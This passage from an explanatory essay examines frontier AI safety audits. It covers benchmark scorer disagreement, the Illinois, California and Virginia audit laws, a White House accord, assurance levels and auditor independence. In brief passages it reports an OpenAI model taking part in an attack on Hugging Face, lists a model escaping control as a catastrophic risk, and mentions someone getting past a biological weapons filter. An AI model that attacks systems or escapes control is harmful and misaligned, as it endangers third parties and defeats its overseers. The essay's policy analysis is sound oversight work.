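A pass rate also isn't the probability of harm in use, because people make some requests far more often than others. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common those requests are. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 80.6% of test requests about violence and extremism and 84.8% of those about sexual content. In real conversations, 8 per 1,000 queries were about violence and extremism and 59 were about sexual content. By their formula, the model would answer about 1.5 violent requests and 9 sexual requests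 per 1,000 queries, although it refused a larger share of the sexual ones. (Their table swaps the two results, which is inconsistent with their figures.) The method measures only frequency, so a rare request for help with a biological weapon would look negligible unless the auditor also weighed the harm.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, tested how much a model's score depends on the benchmark. They took five popular benchmarks that all draw their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies. Each consists of a set of requests and a scorer, another AI model with instructions for judging the answers. They paired every set of requests with every scorer and ran the 25 combinations on 13 openly available models. Each model answered each request once, and all five scorers judged that same answer.

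The table shows what happened to the answers to one benchmark's requests, ForbiddenQuestions.

| Scorer | What it counts as unsafe | Answers judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any real attempt to answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer | about 45% |
| HarmEval | An answer that raises an ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | An answer that seriously violates policy | about 29% |
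| JailbreakBench | An answer with specific harmful details | about 12% |

A claim that these models give unsafe answers to at most 20% of such requests would pass with the last scorer and fail with the other four. The scorers use different definitions of "unsafe", as Epic and its critics did with sepsis, so the results can differ even if no scorer is faulty.

Across the whole experiment, changing the scorer typically moved a model's unsafe rate by 15.5 percentage points (the median standard deviation), and changing the requests moved it by 9.9. The scorer mattered more for only 8 of the 13 models, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this comparison suggestive.

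Rankings were steadier at the top and bottom, which partly supports Hardt's defence of benchmarks. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models, and two models deliberately modified to stop refusing requests were always among the four least safe. In the middle, one model adapted for finance moved nine places depending on the combination. A buyer could use any of these benchmarks to avoid the worst models but couldn't rely on one to choose between two mid-ranked models.

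Agreement also varied with the kind of harm. Khan and Hadfield-Menell measured how similarly different benchmarks ranked the models on the same harm, using a correlation in which 1 means identical rankings. The correlation was 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy. Within a single benchmark, the rankings for privacy and for other harms had a correlation of 0.69, so a model's privacy rank depended more on the choice of benchmark than on any aspect of privacy that the benchmarks all measured. The scorers disagreed most about borderline answers, such as one that explained how data breaches expose people but gave no instructions for causing a breach.

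The 13 models were much smaller than frontier models, and the study didn't cover cyberattacks or biological weapons. But its method could easily be applied to frontier models. A developer that cites a refusal rate could have a second scorer judge the same stored answers and report whether its claim still holds. This would take little extra work because the model doesn't have to answer again.

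## Frontier audit rules of 2026: company promises or common tests

METR could review Anthropic's February risk report only because Anthropic had agreed. Under a law its governor signed on 6 July 2026, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that California and New York already had safety and reporting rules for these companies. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits as well.

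Those audits will mostly check documents that the companies write themselves. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus in state laws and bills, including ones in Michigan and Massachusetts, that developers should have to publish and implement safety frameworks. Lawmakers therefore face the choice that NTIA left open in 2024, between checking a company's own claims and measuring the company against an outside standard.

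### What an Illinois auditor must check

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies its audit rule to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The rule would not cover a developer that built an equally capable model with fewer calculations, however dangerous the model was.

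From 1 January 2028, each of these developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute in one of three ways, which are giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without real human oversight, or escaping control. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased models from theft, and handles models it uses only internally.

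The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommends improvements. The report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has put senior people in charge and given them the power to act. It must describe the auditor's methods and the information reviewed, and the lead auditor signs it.

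This audit covers only one section of the Act. The duty to report a serious incident within 72 hours and the protections for whistleblowers are outside that section, so the auditor doesn't have to check either. The Act lets a developer comply with an approved federal law instead, but only if that law requires audits of incident reporting as well as risk assessment. The federal audit would therefore have to be broader in this respect than the Illinois one.

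### Following the framework, or having a good one

The auditor must determine whether the developer follows its framework, but the Act does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework is strict enough. The table shows how this works for some of the main requirements.

| Requirement | What the auditor can establish | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Describe thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Whether the framework describes them and the developer applied them | How high they are |
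| Describe how it reduces risks | Whether it took the measures it described | How strong the measures are |
| Describe how it reviews safeguards before release | Whether the review took place as described | What counts as adequate |
| Describe its use of outside evaluators | Whether it used them as described | How much they test and see |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Whether the statements are false or misleading | What to make statements about |

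The auditor's recommendations are limited in the same way, to the company's "policies and processes for ensuring compliance", so an auditor who thought a biological risk threshold was far too high would have no duty to say so. The Act doesn't forbid an opinion on the threshold, but a company choosing between two auditors may prefer the one who covers only what the Act requires.

The ban on misleading statements requires the auditor to check more than whether the company followed its framework. If a developer publishes that its model poses a very low risk of helping someone build a biological weapon, the auditor has to check both that the company ran the tests it had promised and that the results support the statement. METR did much the same when it accepted Anthropic's conclusion about automated research but not the survey behind it. This is close to the audit of verifiable claims that Khlaaf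 wanted. However, the ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time, so an honest mistake may not count as a violation.

### California and Virginia: rules about the auditors

California has concentrated on who may conduct an audit. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that both define a "covered AI audit" as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. California law already requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so these audits too may largely check company promises.

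SB 813 also allows for outside measures. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set up a process for designating "independent verification organizations", which must have expertise in assessing AI risks and in identifying the metrics and methods to use. The agency will convene working groups to help identify standards.

Nobody has to use such an organisation. BSA, a trade association for software companies, welcomed amendments of 24 August that made this clear and removed a plan for the state to develop "minimum compliance and advanced safety standards". In an earlier version, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a covered audit could be either a check of compliance with state law or a second kind of assessment. A still earlier version would have let private bodies certify AI models. If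 somebody sued over an injury, a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. This presumption would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification, but, like the one in the EU AI Act, it would also have made a weak test more harmful. Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, now describes the law as a "voluntary flexible framework" in a press release from his office.

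AB 1405 requires a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only auditors on the register may sell or conduct covered audits. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) adds that people will be able to report misconduct to the agency, which can investigate auditors and remove them from the register.

Virginia is further behind. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend a law, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, which supports such laws and advised on the Illinois bill, expects Virginia's legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

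### The White House accord and a common tester

The federal government has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that each company agreed to adopt "robust internal controls" and to have an outside auditor assess whether they are working. A committee of the company's board receives the auditor's reports. The accord is voluntary, though its text says it "may make sense to codify these steps" later.

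In December the companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

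The auditors are due a month before the standards they will audit against, whereas accountants check the criteria first. An auditor who arrives early could push for stricter standards, but would later be judging rules they had helped write. The companies also haven't set a date for the auditors to finish.

The accord will probably lead to claim-based audits in which each company writes its own claim. If a company's minimum standard is to test each model for cyberattack skills before release, the auditor can check that it ran the tests. Another company's minimum may be lower, so customers couldn't tell from two favourable reports which company was safer.

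Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that a US-led standards body test models instead. OpenAI supported the two California bills but also wanted national rules, and Xinhua quotes its call for "mandatory, capability-based" requirements. A common tester could give every developer's model the same hacking challenges under the same conditions, and no developer could choose its own threshold. Common tests are compatible with audits of company promises. An auditor could check whether Google's filters were switched on while a standards body measured what the company's models could do.

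A standards body would still need to show that its tests predict real harm and to justify its pass marks. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it "remains notoriously difficult to construct evaluations" that reliably measure what assessors want them to. If a national body misjudged a test, the error would affect every developer's models rather than one company's.

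### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, combines the two approaches by having auditors verify a company's claims and also compare its conduct with regulations and industry best practice. Brundage and colleagues want these audits to cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and wider social effects such as addiction to chatbots. They also want auditors to look at the whole company, because a model may do well in isolated tests while the company protects the model's weights poorly or uses a riskier, unreleased model internally.

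Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how confident a reader can be in an audit's findings.

| Level | How the auditor works | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses a particular system | The best of current practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and looks at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
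| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted and covers the full range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out any deception by the company that would materially affect the findings | Not yet feasible |

In the email case, an auditor who read only the agent's own log would be near the bottom of this scale, and one who could also read an independent gateway's log would be higher. The higher levels matter most when a company has a strong reason to hide something, such as when a launch worth billions of dollars depends on the result.

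Assurance levels don't measure how strict the audit criteria are. If a company promises only to "consider" biological risks before a release, an AAL-4 audit could show almost beyond doubt that it did so, and the public would be no safer. Readers need to know both the assurance level and the standard the company met, and a company could advertise a high level to distract from a weak standard.

Brundage and colleagues partly avoid this by requiring an outside comparison as well as a check of each company's claims. The comparison is weaker where no regulation applies, because "industry best practice" depends on what the same few companies do. If they all promised little, an auditor would find each of them in line with the others. The paper's proposed "auditor of auditors" would help. It would be a non-profit body, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of listed US companies, and its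 standards would need the government's final approval. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they have an interest in the demand for audits, though that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

### Promising little and passing

An audit of a company's own promises can actually favour a company that promises less. Suppose one developer's framework contains 12 promises that an auditor can check, such as running a certain biology test before every release, and another's contains only two. If each developer has an independent 95% chance of keeping any given promise for a year, the chance of breaking at least one is:

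- for the developer with 12 promises, 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%
- for the developer with two, 1 − 0.95² = 10%

The auditor is more than four times as likely to find a broken promise at the company that promised more. Illinois also gives developers a financial reason for caution, because one that breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. These sums are small for such companies, since $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue for one that just reaches the $500 million revenue threshold. But a company found to have broken its word could also lose customers.

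The Act limits how little a company can promise. The framework must cover all ten subjects, so a developer can't leave out thresholds. The developer must publish the framework, which lets critics compare it with others, and must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. But a developer can still set a threshold that no model will ever reach. A threshold of 125%, like the one Ho and Berg noticed, would comply because the rule only requires a description of thresholds.

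The objection is therefore correct about what a favourable Illinois report will mean, but the audits can still be useful. An auditor who compared Anthropic's promises with its records could have found the eleven-month gap in its biological weapons filters, which a common test of the model would have missed. That gap would have been worth finding whether or not Anthropic's framework was strict enough overall.

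The simplest fix would be to ask the auditor to judge both whether the company kept its promises and whether those promises meet an outside minimum. Illinois could write that minimum into law, or refer to standards that California's working groups or a national body produce. Until then, an auditor could at least report how many promises were checkable and how many the company kept, so that readers could distinguish a company that kept 11 of 12 from one that kept two of two.

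Accountancy standards might already give an auditor some grounds to object to a weak framework. The Act requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but doesn't name any. If auditors of AI companies adopted ISAE 3000's rule against criteria with important omissions, they could refuse to base a favourable report on an empty framework. It is uncertain whether Illinois officials would read the Act this way.

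### How quickly common tests age

A national test would avoid the problem of weak promises, but it might not stay useful for long. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro more than tripled in eight months, which is less than the time there would be between two annual audits in Illinois. If legislators had written specific questions into a statute, they would probably have had to update them before many auditors had used them.

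A standards body could replace its tests faster than a legislature could, but it would have to keep scores comparable. It could give the old and new tests to the same ten models and work out which score on the new test corresponds to the old pass mark. This works only if the old test can still distinguish between the models. If all ten score close to 100% on it, the comparison provides almost no information, so the body has to introduce a new test before scores on the old one get that high. It also has to keep the questions private so that they don't end up in models' training data.

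The objection applies mainly to fixed questions. New York's Local Law 144 prescribes a formula, and an auditor who applies it to each year's applicants gets new data each time. A frontier test could work the same way. Each year, the rules might require a test that gives half of a new group of volunteers access to the newest model and compares how far each half gets with a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task. The task might need updating as equipment changes, but the comparison with people who have no model would still make sense. Such studies cost far more than a set of questions, which is a good reason to use them less often.

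A stronger complaint is that common tests measure what a model can do but miss what its company does. No score shows whether managers ignored a warning, who can copy the model's weights, or whether staff use an unreleased model without the promised checks. Some conduct can still be held to a common measure. Illinois gives every developer the same 72 hours to report a serious incident, or 24 if it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and developers can't set themselves a longer deadline. An auditor would still need internal records, because the 72 hours begin only when the company has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A company that was slow to investigate could therefore report long after an incident and still meet the deadline.

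### Who hires the auditor

Under the Illinois Act, the developer chooses its auditor and pays for the work. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient. New York's hiring audits have the same weakness.

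California's rules for registered auditors became weaker as the bill went through the legislature. CalMatters' record of AB 1405 shows that an earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law forbids auditors to seek or accept a job with the company only while they are taking part in the audit. It also bans interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. An auditor could therefore give a company a favourable report and apply for a job there days later, unless the agency treated this as a breach of the general rule. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods in both directions, and standard contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a sympathetic auditor.

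The Transparency Coalition argues that reputation keeps auditors honest, and it cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the accounts of the fraudulent energy company Enron. The example also counts against the argument, because Andersen approved the accounts despite having one of the best-known names in accounting to lose.

Refusing payment, as METR does, doesn't make an evaluator fully independent either, because it still needs access to the companies' models. In 2026 METR investigated an incident in which an OpenAI model took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The investigation used about $400,000 in free credits that OpenAI provided for its models, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office. OpenAI could have made the work much harder by refusing the credits.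 METR also used a model from the same family as the one involved in the attack, and investigators who rely on a related model have to consider whether it shares the faults they are looking for.

A public body could collect the money and hire the auditors. In Illinois, the Act already charges each large developer its share of the cost of administering the law. If the state added the price of the audits to that fee and assigned the auditors itself, developers would still pay but couldn't replace an auditor for being too critical. The state would need enough expertise to choose well, and auditors might worry about pleasing officials instead.

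### What the auditor and the public can see

An Illinois auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. Such limits are reasonable for a document explaining how somebody got past a biological weapons filter. They are a bigger obstacle when the auditor has to match millions of conversations against a log of filter checks, which nobody can do by reading on-site without a computer. Much will depend on who decides what is "reasonably necessary", which the Act doesn't specify.

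The Act also doesn't expressly entitle the auditor to test the model or interview employees. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to model internals, staff, and records of training, computing use and management decisions. For the most sensitive material, they suggest either letting a few members of the audit team see it under a strict confidentiality agreement or having an AI system analyse it and report only the results. The second method would protect secrets, but the auditor would need evidence that the system's summaries were accurate.

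Outside Illinois, access usually depends on individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether it is published. The White House accord gets six companies to sign such contracts, but that alone doesn't remove their influence.

In Illinois, the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The developer makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and must describe what kind of information it removed and why. State officials normally receive the redacted copy too. The Act gives them no clear right to demand the full one, though another clause protects any unredacted copy they hold from public disclosure. A regulator who doubted a redaction might therefore have to go to court to see what was removed.

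An annual report can also become outdated quickly, because a company may change its model or filters a week after the auditor signs. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions change. Automated checks would cover fast-changing parts, such as filter settings, and a major release or incident would trigger a new review. Illinois requires developers to send officials regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but these come from the company, not the auditor. They are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule.

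### Whether audits change what companies do

Some evidence suggests that outside evaluations change companies' products, but little of it concerns frontier developers. The companies named in *Gender Shades* soon released more accurate software, though it is unclear how much of the improvement was due to the audit. METR expected Anthropic to correct parts of its risk report, but such corrections would not show that Anthropic built or released its models differently.

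New York's experience is less encouraging, because few of the employers that Wright and colleagues checked had posted an audit, and enforcement was weak. Illinois has fewer companies to watch, and each must file a disclosure statement with the state from January 2027, so a missing audit will be much easier to notice. Audits may still have little effect if nobody acts on bad findings. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties, but private citizens can't sue under the Act. Brundage and colleagues hope to add other pressure by making audits a condition of government contracts. They also want national governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies.

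The Illinois reports could eventually provide better evidence, because the same companies will undergo an audit every year. If an auditor finds in 2028 that a developer skipped a promised test, the 2029 report should show whether it ran the test the next time. Researchers would also have to compare the developer's frameworks from the two years, because the 2029 report would show no deviation whether the developer kept its promise or deleted it.
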